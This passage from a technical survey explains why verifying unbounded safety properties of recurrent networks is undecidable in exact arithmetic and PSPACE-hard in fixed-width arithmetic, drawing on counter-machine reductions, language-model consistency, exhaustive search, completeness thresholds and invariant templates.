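Nothing changes d, so the program jumps back to line 0 forever while c grows. The network passes through the states (pc, c, d) = (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. If line 0 adds 1 to d instead, the network reaches (2, 0, 1) after two steps and the program stops.

This construction shows that the problem is undecidable even with integer weights, a single starting point and no outside input, so the difficulty does not come from the many sequences a user might supply. It does not come from close comparisons either, because pc is always a whole number and a violation raises it a full unit above its value in any safe state.

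The network needs six hidden layers, but an Elman network applies only one layer per step. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore give a version with one wide hidden layer, which takes seven passes for each step of the program. A marker moves through seven positions so that the property applies only at every seventh pass. One pass of this network has the form x → V ReLU(Wx + b) + e. With the hidden layer's values h as the state, the update is h → ReLU(WVh + We + b), which is an Elman network with constant input. Schilling and Zimmermann credit Hyötyniemi (1996) with the first encoding of two-counter machines in ReLU recurrent networks.

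### Precision that grows with the logarithm of the length

Alsmann and Lange use Minsky machines differently, for state space models. Their model reads a word that describes a complete run of the program, rather than running the program itself. Each symbol in the word gives an action and the line that follows it. The model accepts the word only if the run is correct and ends at the stop line. It accepts some word exactly when the program stops.

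The model has three layers. The first adds up the changes to each counter, so its state holds the counters' current values. The second stores the previous line of the program and checks that the action was allowed there, that no counter fell below 0, and that each test for 0 was correct. The third adds up the errors, and the output is "accept" if the total is 0 and the last symbol names the stop line. Every layer updates its state linearly with the same matrix at each step, and the non-linear units act only on the layer's output. The problem is therefore undecidable even if the recurrence is linear.

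To recall the previous line, the model stores each bit of its description with the update

hₜ = ¼hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If the current bit is 0, h is at most 1/12 when the previous bit was 0, and between 1/4 and 1/3 when it was 1. If the current bit is 1, both ranges move up by 1. The four ranges are far enough apart that a few ReLU units can compute the previous bit from h, even if rounding changes the later digits of h. Alsmann and Lange show that six bits are enough.

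Apart from the error total, only the counters grow. A counter rises by at most 1 per symbol, so a word of n symbols needs counters of about log₂ n bits, and a run of a million steps needs about 20 bits. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. The reduction from the string puzzle would fail at this precision, because a row of a million tiles may need fractions of three million bits.

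With logarithmic precision, the model has finitely many possible states for any given length. This does not make the problem decidable, because the number of states grows with the length, and no finite search covers them all. With a constant number of bits, however, the counters eventually overflow, and the problem is in PSPACE.

### Turing machines and real weights

The best-known result of this kind is Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's 1995 simulation of Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Siegelmann and Sontag store the tape as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the machine's current position. They encode each stack as a single base-4 fraction, in which the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. A stack with the bit 1 on top and the bit 0 beneath it is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

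Their units use the function sat(v), which equals v between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. The top bit of a nonempty stack q is sat(4q − 2). Pushing a bit a onto q gives q/4 + (2a + 1)/4, and popping a top bit a from q gives 4q − (2a + 1). The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps between the values, so a continuous function can read the top bit exactly. The update hₜ = ¼hₜ₋₁ + xₜ in the previous section's state space model leaves gaps for the same reason.

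Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, describe the result as an architecture with 886 hidden units that can simulate any Turing machine, at one machine step per network step. They convert it to ReLU with the identity sat(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1), which doubles the number of units. The original network computes its answer after the input has ended. In Chen and colleagues' version, the network reads another copy of the same letter at each step, so a longer input gives it more time. If the machine stops after T steps, the difference between two particular units is 1 at step T and 0 at every other step. If it never stops, the difference is always 0. "The difference stays 0" is therefore another unbounded safety property that no verifier can decide for every such network.

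All these constructions use rational weights. Real weights would make networks more powerful, because a single real number can hold unlimited information. Suppose we list all computer programs and set the nth base-4 digit of a weight w to 3 if the nth program eventually stops and to 1 if it does not. A network could load w into a stack and remove one digit per step until it reached the nth. It could then determine whether the nth program stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. In 1994, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that networks with real weights can recognise any set of binary strings, given exponential time.

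Nobody could give such a network to a verifier, because no program can print the infinitely many digits of the weight w, so w has no finite description that a computer could use. Restricting the weights to numbers whose digits a program can print would make the input finite, but no algorithm can always tell from such a program whether a weight is exactly 0 or a tiny positive number. If a network outputs ReLU(w) at its first step, deciding whether the output is ever positive would then be impossible even at horizon 1. Trained networks store their weights in finitely many bits, so the weights are rational and these additional difficulties do not arise.

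### Why violations are easier to find than safety is to prove

For piecewise linear networks with rational weights, undecidability rules out a verifier that can prove every safe network safe. Detecting unsafe networks is still semi-decidable, because a verifier can check one horizon after another, and the theorem of Hosseini and colleagues on bounded queries ensures that each check halts.

If the system may start from any point in a region, a verifier cannot try the starting points one by one, because there are infinitely many. Schilling and Zimmermann solve this with Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite words. Such an automaton can read the binary digits of several real numbers in parallel and check whether the numbers satisfy a linear inequality, or whether one vector is a ReLU network's output for another. Combining k copies gives an automaton for k passes through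 the control loop. A standard test then shows whether any starting point leads to a bad state after exactly k passes, and the search tries each k in turn. The method also works when the controlled system has several modes with different linear rules, as in some models of adaptive cruise control.

The set of safe networks is not semi-decidable. If some procedure halted on exactly the safe networks, running it alongside the search for violations would give a complete verifier, and the reductions show that none exists.

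The same argument limits every method that proves safety with inductive invariants. Suppose a tool draws its invariants from a family with two features:

- A program can list the descriptions of all the sets in the family, one after another.
- For any set in the list, another program can decide whether it is an inductive invariant of a given network and contains no bad state.

Going through the list would eventually prove the safety of any network that has a suitable invariant in the family. If only finitely many safe networks lacked one, a programmer could add those exceptions to the tool by hand, and safety would be semi-decidable. Safety is not semi-decidable, so infinitely many safe networks have no suitable invariant in the family.

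Boxes with rational corners form such a family, as do finite unions of polyhedra with rational coefficients. For ReLU networks, checking one of these sets requires only linear arithmetic. Sets defined by polynomial inequalities also qualify, because Tarski's algorithm can check them. With a richer family, a verifier can prove more networks safe, but never all the safe ones.

Every safe network has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach. A tool could describe this set for any network as "all states that this network can reach", but it could not always decide whether the set contains a bad state, because that is the original verification problem.

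Replacing invariants with general mathematical proofs does not remove the limit, because a program can also list and check formal proofs. For example, a two-counter program can search all proofs in standard set theory for a contradiction, and the matching ReLU network is safe exactly when no contradiction exists. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove that this network is safe, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

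No algorithm can compute a completeness threshold for every network and property. If one could, a bounded verifier could check all sequences up to that length and stop, which would decide whether the property holds at every length, an undecidable problem. The length at which the first violation appears can therefore grow faster with the size of the network than any computable function.

### What Chen and colleagues prove for language models

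Chen and colleagues study language models and ask about probabilities rather than a set of bad states. Their networks have one ReLU layer with rational weights. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every next symbol, including a marker that ends the string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities assigned to its symbols and the end marker.

Such a model may put some probability on never ending, so the probabilities of all finite strings may add up to less than 1. Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if the total is 1, and prove that no algorithm can decide this for every network. Their proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine while reading copies of a single letter. While the machine runs, the probability of ending the string at step t is 1/(1 + e²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾), which falls so quickly that finite strings have a total probability below 15%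 if the machine never stops. If the machine stops at step T, another unit starts to grow and eventually drives the probability of ending towards 1. The network is therefore consistent exactly when the machine stops.

The same network shows that no algorithm can always decide whether some string has a probability above a given threshold. If the machine never stops, every string has a probability below 0.12. If it stops at step T, the string with 3T + 5 letters has a probability of at least 0.25. A method with an allowed error of 0.05 in the probabilities would still have to distinguish these two cases, so allowing this error does not make the problem decidable.

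For consistent networks, it is decidable whether any string has a probability above a threshold c. An algorithm can list the strings and add up their probabilities. It returns "yes" if it finds a string above c, and "no" once the total exceeds 1 − c, because no remaining string can then have a probability above c. The algorithm always halts, but there is no predictable limit on how long it takes. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string. If the string's length is limited to a polynomial in the network's size, the problem is NP-complete.

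This algorithm is complete for the class of consistent networks, but no algorithm can recognise every member of that class, so a user cannot always know in advance whether the guarantee applies to a given network. If the network is inconsistent, the algorithm may run forever. A completeness guarantee for a class of networks is much more useful if there is also a way to check which networks belong to it.

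Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether two networks assign the same probability to every string. Their proof compares two networks. The first always gives the letter and the end marker a probability of 1/2 each, and the second does the same unless a simulated machine stops. The two are therefore equivalent exactly when the machine never stops. This result matters for compression, where an engineer replaces a large network with a smaller one and wants proof that the probabilities haven't changed. For the same reason, no algorithm can always find the smallest network equivalent to a given one.

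### A version of Rice's theorem

A property of a program is extensional if it depends only on the output the program gives for each input, not on how the program computes it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide such a property for all programs unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove a version for what they call RNN machines and conclude that every nontrivial extensional property of RNNs is undecidable.

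An RNN machine is quite different from an Elman network. It has unlimited registers, each of which can hold a natural number of any size. Its program can add 1 to a register, subtract 1, set it to 0, jump to another instruction, or halt. Other instructions add vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, and apply ReLU. After reading its input, the machine can run for any number of steps, and it may never halt.

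The registers and jumps alone can run any computer program. In the proof, an RNN machine converts its input vectors to a natural number, runs an ordinary register program on that number and converts the result back to vectors. The argument would still work if the machine had no instructions for vectors or ReLU. Dantsin and Wolpert's theorem is therefore about a general programming language with neural operations added.

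The general statement is false for ordinary ReLU RNNs. For example, "the output for the one-item sequence x₁ = 1 is positive" is an extensional property that some networks have and others lack, and computing one step is enough to decide it. The same property is undecidable for an RNN machine because the machine may never halt on that input. Every safety property with a fixed horizon is also extensional, including the linear ones that bounded verifiers can decide.

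One of Dantsin and Wolpert's examples is robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that sufficiently small changes to any input cause only small changes to the output. An RNN machine can compute discontinuous functions because it can jump to different instructions for different inputs. An ordinary ReLU RNN combines continuous functions at every step, so its output is continuous over sequences of any fixed length, and every such network is robust by this definition. Robustness checks for real networks usually test whether the output can move by more than a specific amount, which is a harder question.

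The proofs that unbounded safety is undecidable for ordinary RNNs therefore rely on the reductions from string puzzles, counter machines and Turing machines, not on this version of Rice's theorem.

### Why a particular network may still be provable

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. For one network and one property, the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", so a program that simply prints the right word is correct. The theorems show that no single program gives the right answer for every network in the class. They do not show that a particular network is hard to verify, or how often a tool will fail in practice.

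The three-line program that loops forever has a short safety proof, even though it belongs to the class that makes verification undecidable. The proof uses the set of states with pc between 0 and 1, c at least 0, and d equal to 0. There, the line-0 units give 1 − pc, the line-1 units give pc, and the jump changes pc by −2pc. The new value of pc is therefore pc + (1 − pc) + pc − 2pc = 1 − pc, which is again between 0 and 1. The counter c never falls and d stays at 0, so each step stays in the set. The set contains the starting state and no state with pc = 2, so it is an inductive invariant that proves the program never stops.

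Dantsin and Wolpert likewise note that their result does not rule out algorithms that work on restricted classes of networks. They compare this with ordinary software, where verified programs exist even though general program verification is undecidable.

The reductions use hand-designed networks, so they don't show whether trained networks avoid these difficulties. However, Chen and colleagues show that training does not guarantee good behaviour on long sequences. They describe a two-layer network whose only training example is the one-letter string "a". The gradient is 0 for every parameter, so training leaves the network unchanged. But at steps beyond the training example, the probability of another letter approaches 1 so quickly that the network may never end the string.

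## Finite precision: the network as a finite-state machine

The undecidability proofs all rely on a hidden state that can hold unlimited digits or arbitrarily large counts, which computers do not provide. In fixed-width arithmetic, where every number is stored in the same finite number of bits, a recurrent network has finitely many states, so a complete verifier for unbounded properties exists.

Suppose the network carries d numbers of b bits each from one step to the next. Its hidden state is then a string of db bits, which has at most 2ᵈᵇ values. An input made of m such numbers has at most 2ᵐᵇ values. A verifier can therefore try everything:

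1. Start a list that contains only the initial state.
2. Take an unprocessed state from the list and compute the next state for every allowed input.
3. If one of these next states gives a bad output, stop and report "unsafe". Otherwise, add the ones that are new to the list.
4. Repeat until every state on the list has had its turn, then report "safe".

No state enters the list twice, so the search ends after at most 2ᵈᵇ rounds. If the answer is "safe", the finished list is the smallest inductive invariant.

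The search needs only a fixed rule that computes the next state from the current state and the input. The search works for LSTM cells and tanh units as well as for ReLU, because tanh on a computer is a routine that turns one bit pattern into another, so Tarski's open question about exponentials does not arise. The rule must specify how every operation rounds and the order in which the machine adds the terms of a long sum, since that order can change the result.

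### The one-unit network in steps of 0.5

Suppose the one-unit network with w = 1/2 can store only multiples of 0.5. Its inputs are then the 13 multiples of 0.5 between −3 and 3. With the constant input 3, the result depends on the rounding rule:

| Step | Nearest, ties to even: before rounding | Stored | Truncation: before rounding | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
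| 3 | 5.25 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5.75 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.5 |

"Ties to even" means that a value midway between two whole numbers of half-steps rounds to the even number, so 5.25 (10.5 half-steps) rounds to 10 half-steps and 5.75 (11.5 half-steps) rounds to 12.

Under both rules, a larger number never rounds to less than a smaller number does, so the constant input 3 still produces the largest possible state at each step. "v stays below 6" therefore holds at every length with truncation, as it does in exact arithmetic, but fails at step 5 with rounding to nearest. Rounding can also make a false property true. "v never exceeds 5.5" is false in exact arithmetic, where v reaches 5.625 at step 4, but true with truncation.

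The exhaustive search covers only 156 cases here. With truncation, the network can reach 7 different values within one step, 10 within two, 11 within three and 12 within four. A fifth step adds no new values, so the search stops after evaluating all 12 values with each of the 13 inputs.

Digital filter designers know this effect well. A single-pole filter multiplies its previous output by a constant a and adds the new input, which makes it the one-unit network without the ReLU. With zero input, a stable filter's output should decay to zero, but rounding can leave it stuck at a nonzero value or oscillating forever, which is called a limit cycle. *Verifying Fixed-Point Digital Filters using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2013) includes a filter with a = 0.5 whose output starts to repeat after n = 2. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014) reports a controller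 that enters a limit cycle on zero input if its last four outputs were all 2.

Both works search only a bounded number of steps for a repeated stretch of output. If the stretch covers everything the filter stores and the input stays constant, one repetition proves that the cycle lasts forever.

### Where the undecidability proofs fail

The reduction from Post's correspondence problem writes each row of tiles backwards after a binary point. The oldest digits are therefore the least significant, so rounding erases the beginning of each row.

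Suppose tile A is the only tile. It adds 1 to the top row and 11 to the bottom row, so the bottom row is always twice as long and the puzzle has no solution. In exact arithmetic, p and q never meet. If the network keeps four binary places and drops the rest, they do:

| Copies of tile A | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 15/16 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 15/16 |
| 4 | 15/16 | 15/16 |

After four tiles, p − q is 0, which was supposed to signal a solution. A complete verifier for the four-place network correctly reports "unsafe", but that result no longer means the puzzle has a solution.

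Counters overflow when they become too large. *Verification of Magnitude and Phase Responses in Fixed-Point Digital Filters* (2017) distinguishes saturation, where a value outside the range becomes the nearest end of the range, from wrap-around, where a value that passes the maximum continues from the minimum. Adding 1 to an 8-bit signed counter at 127 leaves it at 127 with saturation and changes it to −128 with wrap-around. Suppose a two-counter program adds 1 to a counter 200 times and then counts back down to 0. With saturation, the network's counter reaches 0 after 127 subtractions instead of 200, so the network no longer simulates the program.

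Floating-point counters fail before they overflow. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a counter that rises by 1 stops there. A counter-based reduction therefore needs precision that grows with the length of the sequence, though only logarithmically.

### How long the shortest violation can be

Alsmann and Lange use the finite number of states to bound the length of the shortest word that a state space model accepts. A model with L layers, each carrying d numbers of b bits, has Ldb bits of memory at any point in the word.

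Suppose the model accepts a word, and its memory state is the same after symbol i as after a later symbol j. If symbols i + 1 to j are deleted, the model continues from the same state with the same remaining symbols, so it accepts the shorter word too. Repeating this deletion gives an accepted word in which no memory state occurs twice.

Alsmann and Lange conclude that if a model accepts any word at all, it accepts one with at most 2²ᴸᵈᵇ symbols. The factor of 2 in the exponent comes from matching two vectors per layer. Comparing only the states before the last symbol gives a smaller bound of 2ᴸᵈᵇ. The last symbol then always stays in place, which matters because the output may depend on it directly. For a single layer with two 6-bit numbers, the smaller bound is 4,096 symbols, while the published one is about 16.8 million.

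If "accept" stands for a bad output, checking all words up to the bound is enough to cover every length. Alsmann and Lange also use the bound in a search that needs little memory. The search guesses a word one symbol at a time, stores only the current state and a counter of 2Ldb bits, and stops when the counter reaches the bound.

Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that a real computer, which cannot guess, can search systematically instead, using roughly the square of the memory. To find out whether one state can reach another within 2ᵏ steps, the algorithm tries every possible midpoint. For each, it checks whether the first state can reach the midpoint within half the steps and whether the midpoint can reach the second state within the other half. It does each of these checks the same way, and needs to store only one midpoint at a time for each of the k levels of recursion.

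This places the problem in PSPACE, but the method is far too slow to use. With 4,096 states, 12 levels of halving can require about 2¹⁵⁶ elementary checks, whereas the list-based search processes at most 4,096 states. It is faster because it stores every state visited, but for larger networks that list no longer fits in any memory.

### Why the bit-width and the gates matter

The bound on memory also depends on how the problem states the bit-width. With a width written in unary, a state of Ldb bits is polynomial in the size of the input. With a width written in binary, storing even one state may take exponential memory. Alsmann and Lange can then only place the problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Their results for fixed-width arithmetic are:

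| Bit-width | Diagonal gates | Time-invariant models |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | PSPACE-complete for 6 bits or more | In PSPACE |
| Given in unary | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Given in binary | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The hardness proof for diagonal gates uses the same translation from temporal logic as the one for sequence lengths written in binary. What makes it work here is that six bits are enough, however long the formula. The model reads the sequence backwards, so that "p holds until q does" becomes a condition on what it has already read. One number u keeps track of it:

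uₜ = gₜuₜ₋₁ + qₜ

Here gₜ is 1 if p holds and q does not, and 0 otherwise. The value u becomes 1 when q holds, stays the same when only p holds, and becomes 0 when neither holds.

Alsmann and Lange's update multiplies by p alone and limits the output to 1 afterwards, so its stored value can rise above 1 while p and q both hold for many steps. This is harmless if overflow saturates, but not if it wraps around. Using "p and not q" as the gate avoids the problem, because u is then always 0 or 1.

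Time-invariant models use the same matrix at every step, so they cannot switch between keeping and erasing u in this way. Their NP-hardness comes from the integer-programming reduction for bounded lengths, which uses numbers that grow with the problem, so it gives no lower bound for a fixed width. It is still unknown whether time-invariant models are easier to verify. Alsmann and Lange suggest that the linear update may explain the gap, but rounding and overflow are not linear, so a fixed-width model is not quite a linear system.

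### What carries over to ordinary recurrent networks

The upper bounds apply to ordinary RNNs without change. The deletion argument and the low-memory search use only the fact that the current state and the remaining inputs determine everything that follows. Unbounded safety is therefore in PSPACE for Elman, LSTM and GRU networks if the width is constant or given in unary and one step can be computed in polynomial memory.

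The lower bound needs a separate argument, because Elman networks have no gates. An Elman network also uses the same matrix at every step, but it applies the ReLU inside the loop, and this is enough to build a computer. For p and q equal to 0 or 1, the unit

ReLU(1 − p − q)

gives 1 only if both are 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NOR gates alone. If a circuit has several levels of gates, the network takes several steps per cycle, and a marker keeps track of the level, as in Schilling and Zimmermann's one-layer network. It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a circuit that receives its own output as input ever switches on a particular wire. The sum 1 − p − q is always between −1 and 1, so unbounded safety for ReLU RNNs is PSPACE-hard even with two-bit signed integers.

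*Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (2023) proves a more general equivalence between recurrent networks in floating-point arithmetic and Boolean rules that update bits in discrete steps. Each can be translated into the other with a reasonable increase in size and running time, and the translations cover piecewise polynomial approximations of many common activation functions. They also connect recurrent networks to circuits that take their own output as input, so methods for verifying circuits can be used on networks.

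If the width is given in binary, ordinary ReLU networks are even harder to verify. With exponentially many fractional bits, Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks can store a tape of exponential length without losing a digit. A small network can then simulate any Turing machine whose tape fits, so the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for ReLU RNNs in fixed-point arithmetic. Alsmann and Lange leave the matching lower bound open for state space models. The stack encoding also appears to work for diagonal gates, provided a gate may multiply by 4 to remove a symbol from a stack.

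In all these results, a "safe" answer is no harder to obtain than an "unsafe" one, because any algorithm that always halts within a memory limit can reverse its answer. With exact arithmetic, by contrast, safety is not even semi-decidable.

For recurrent networks, a few bits and a simple property are enough to make verification PSPACE-hard, because a short description can produce an exponentially long run. Quantisation alone does not explain this hardness, as results on feed-forward networks show. In 2020, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* showed that verifying quantised feed-forward networks is PSPACE-hard for properties that can refer to individual bits, and concluded that it is harder than verification in real arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* corrects a common misreading of this result. With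 linear properties, the problem is NP-complete, just as it is in exact arithmetic, and it remains so with bit-level properties if the network is already quantised. PSPACE-hardness arises when the problem combines bit-level properties with a separate bit-width written in binary.

### Completeness thresholds and recurrence diameters

Every finite-state system has a completeness threshold, a number of steps such that checking all runs up to that length is enough to verify runs of any length. The idea comes from bounded model checking, in which a solver searches a circuit or program for violations within k steps and then increases k.

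*Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2004) points out that the smallest threshold is 0 if the property holds, and the length of the shortest counterexample if it does not. Finding this threshold is therefore at least as hard as verifying the property. Tools instead look for a larger number that depends only on how the states are connected.

For safety properties, it is enough for a bounded check to cover the number of steps needed to reach the most distant reachable state from the start, which Clarke and colleagues call the initialized diameter. In the half-step network with truncation, this number is 4, because the state 5.5 takes four steps to reach and all other reachable states take fewer. A bounded check with horizon 4 therefore settles every safety property of that network.

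The diameter is difficult to compute with an ordinary solver. To confirm that it is at most k, the solver has to show that for every longer path there is a shorter one with the same ends. A standard satisfiability query cannot express this combination of "for every" and "there is". *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) proposed using the recurrence diameter instead, which is the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice.

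For each k, starting from zero, a verifier can check whether a violation occurs after k steps and whether any k-step path from the initial state visits only distinct states. If it finds a violation, the network is unsafe. If no such path exists, every path of k or more steps repeats a state, and removing the loop gives a shorter path to the same final state. The network is therefore safe if the verifier has found no violation by then. The procedure always terminates because the network has finitely many states.

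The recurrence diameter can be much larger than necessary. The half-step network with truncation can go from 0 to 5.5 in steps of 0.5, visiting all 12 states, so its recurrence diameter is 11 instead of 4. In a system where every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but a path can visit all the states before it repeats one. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) restates the known result that the recurrence diameter can be exponentially larger than the diameter in the number of state variables.

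The method works very well in a few cases. Biere and colleagues tested it on a barrel shifter, a circuit that rotates the contents of a row of registers. For ten registers of four bits each, one solver took 1 second to prove the recurrence diameter and 55 seconds to prove the property. An older method, which represents whole sets of states at once, ran out of memory at seven registers. But for a circuit that controls access to a shared resource, they had no bound on the length of a counterexample, so they could show only that there was none of length 5 or 10.

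For recurrent networks in general, no small threshold exists. The NOR construction can produce a binary counter, and a counter with 40 one-bit cells takes about 1.1 trillion ticks to reach the state where every cell is 1. If the bad output occurs only in that state, checking the first billion steps will not find it.

Computing the recurrence diameter may itself be infeasible. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) states that the problem is NP-hard if the input lists all the states, and NEXP-hard if the input is a short description that generates them. A network's weights are a short description of this kind.

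Clarke and colleagues explain that the solver's running time can be doubly exponential in n, the number of state bits. The threshold can be close to 2ⁿ, so the final query may have exponentially many variables, and the solver can take time exponential in that number. Exploring the states directly takes only singly exponential time. Bounded search is still popular because it finds short counterexamples quickly and some real circuits have small diameters.

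### How many states a small network has

An LSTM carries two numbers per unit, the output and the cell value. The table gives the number of bit patterns that its state can take:

| Network | Numbers carried | Bits of state | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1 unit, 8-bit | 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| LSTM, 1 unit, 32-bit | 2 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| LSTM, 16 units, 8-bit | 32 | 256 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
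| LSTM, 16 units, 32-bit | 32 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A laptop can search the first network completely, since 65,536 states with 256 inputs each make 16.8 million cases. No computer could ever list the states of the last network, although it is no larger than many controllers in verification papers. Most of its bit patterns may be unreachable, but a verifier does not know in advance which ones, except that LSTM outputs always lie between −1 and 1. That restriction removes only about one bit per unit.

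Recent language models have far larger states. *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches* (2026) studies low-precision storage for Mamba-2, a state space model. Each Mamba-2 layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head carries 64 × 128 numbers. At 4 bits per number, one head has 32,768 bits of state, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible states.

These storage schemes also complicate the count. In one of that paper's setups, the program rounds only every eighth state it writes, so the hidden state has full precision most of the time and the position in the cycle of eight becomes part of the state. In *STEPQuant* (2026), the nominally 4-bit Q-Mamba format takes 4.375 bits per value, including metadata. Any metadata that changes from step to step is also part of the state.

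Each storage format produces a different finite-state machine, sometimes with very different behaviour. *STEPQuant* reports that storing the state of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model in Q-Mamba's 8-bit format raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.95%, while the 4-bit format raises it by 63.6%. STEPQuant's own method closely matches the 32-bit model at 6 bits. These results measure average quality and don't prove how the model behaves on every input. A proof for one format would not automatically apply to another.

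### What verifiers have handled

Exhaustive checking works when the state has only a few coordinates. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applies it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which neural networks repeatedly choose a manoeuvre as two aircraft move. The method rounds positions to 250 feet, speeds to 50 feet per second and angles to 1.5 degrees.

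The rounded system is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system is unsafe, and a finer grid led to a counterexample in the original system at 964.1 feet per second. The networks in this study could be large because the verifier enumerated the states of the aircraft, not the values inside the networks.

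Symbolic tools avoid listing states one by one. A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of bit strings as a graph that shares common parts, so the graph can be small even when the set is huge. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses these diagrams for binarised feed-forward networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1. It describes an earlier diagram-based method as limited to toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 outputs.

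Other tools translate the program that runs the network into a formula about bits. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) presents the first open-source verifier for neural network code that accounts for finite precision. One of its strategies is k-induction, which can prove a property for sequences of every length with two queries. The first checks that no violation occurs in the first k steps. The second checks that k safe states in a row, starting from any state, can lead only to another safe state. For the half-step network with truncation, k = 1 is enough, since no state up to 5.5 leads above 5.5. If the second query also requires the k states to be distinct, k-induction is complete for finite-state systems, because k can be raised until it exceeds the length of every path without repeated states. The k needed can be as large as the recurrence diameter.

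*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about recurrent code. It introduces a benchmark of 912 verification tasks in C, with known answers, that use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Eighty of the tasks concern Hopfield networks, recurrent networks that restore corrupted patterns. The networks have 4 to 64 units, use tanh or a similar function, SoftSign, and run for one to four steps.

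Manino and colleagues gave eight established software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the benchmark's tasks and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one neural layer at a time. The wrong verdicts are a more serious problem than the missing ones, because a tool that wrongly reports "safe" is unsound.

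SoftSign shows why such code is hard to reason about. The function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.00000286. Manino and colleagues determine the right answers for the benchmark's Hopfield tasks by running each network on its smallest and largest allowed inputs, which assumes that a larger input never gives a smaller output. For the SoftSign networks, that assumption could fail in the last digits, which matters if a threshold equals one of the computed extremes.

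## Completeness relative to a template of invariants

The exhaustive search for fixed-width networks builds its inductive invariant as a list of states. When the arithmetic is exact, or there are too many states to list, a verifier needs a shorter description, such as a lower and an upper limit for each unit. A template fixes the form of this description, and the verifier looks for values of the free parameters. Such a verifier can be complete relative to its template, meaning that it finds a proof whenever some set of that form provides one.

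### Three separate conditions

Three conditions together ensure that a verifier of this kind proves a true property:

- The template is adequate, meaning that it contains an inductive invariant with no bad state.
- The check is exact, meaning that the verifier correctly determines, for any set of this form, whether a step can leave it and whether it contains a bad state.
- The search is complete, meaning that the verifier finds suitable parameters if there are any.

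Whether a template is adequate depends on the network and the property. A verifier is complete relative to its template if its check is exact and its search is complete. It can still fail on a safe network, because for every family of sets that a program can list and check, some safe networks have no suitable invariant in that family.

In the one-unit network with w = 1/2, v always stays below 6, but no closed interval [0, c] can prove it. From a state in [0, c], the largest possible next state is c/2 + 3, so the interval is inductive exactly when c/2 + 3 ≤ c, which means c ≥ 6. Proving the property would require c < 6. The template of closed intervals is therefore inadequate for this property, although the half-open interval [0, 6) proves it. Closed intervals are adequate for "v stays below 7", because any c with 6 ≤ c < 7 works.

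Sometimes neither kind of interval is enough. *Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs* (Gawlitza and Monniaux, 2012) discusses a program that starts with the whole number i = 0 and adds 2 as long as i is less than 10. The value never exceeds 10, but every interval that contains 0 and 10 also contains 9, which the program never reaches, and a step from 9 leads to 11.

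Verification can fail even with an adequate template if the check for inductiveness is inexact. In the example by Hosseini and colleagues where the output z always stays at 0, no step can raise z, so every interval [0, u] is inductive, including the single point 0. Interval arithmetic loses no precision over any number of steps for some other networks, but here it adds 1 to the upper limit at every step, so the check rejects every interval. Replacing the term ReLU(x₂ − x₁) in the update with the tightest straight line above it reduces the increase to 1/2 per step, but every interval is still rejected.

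The check becomes exact if the verifier treats x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ < x₁ as separate cases. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* uses splits of this kind at selected time steps. The splits make a ReLU unit exact on each branch, but only tighten the bounds for tanh and sigmoid units.

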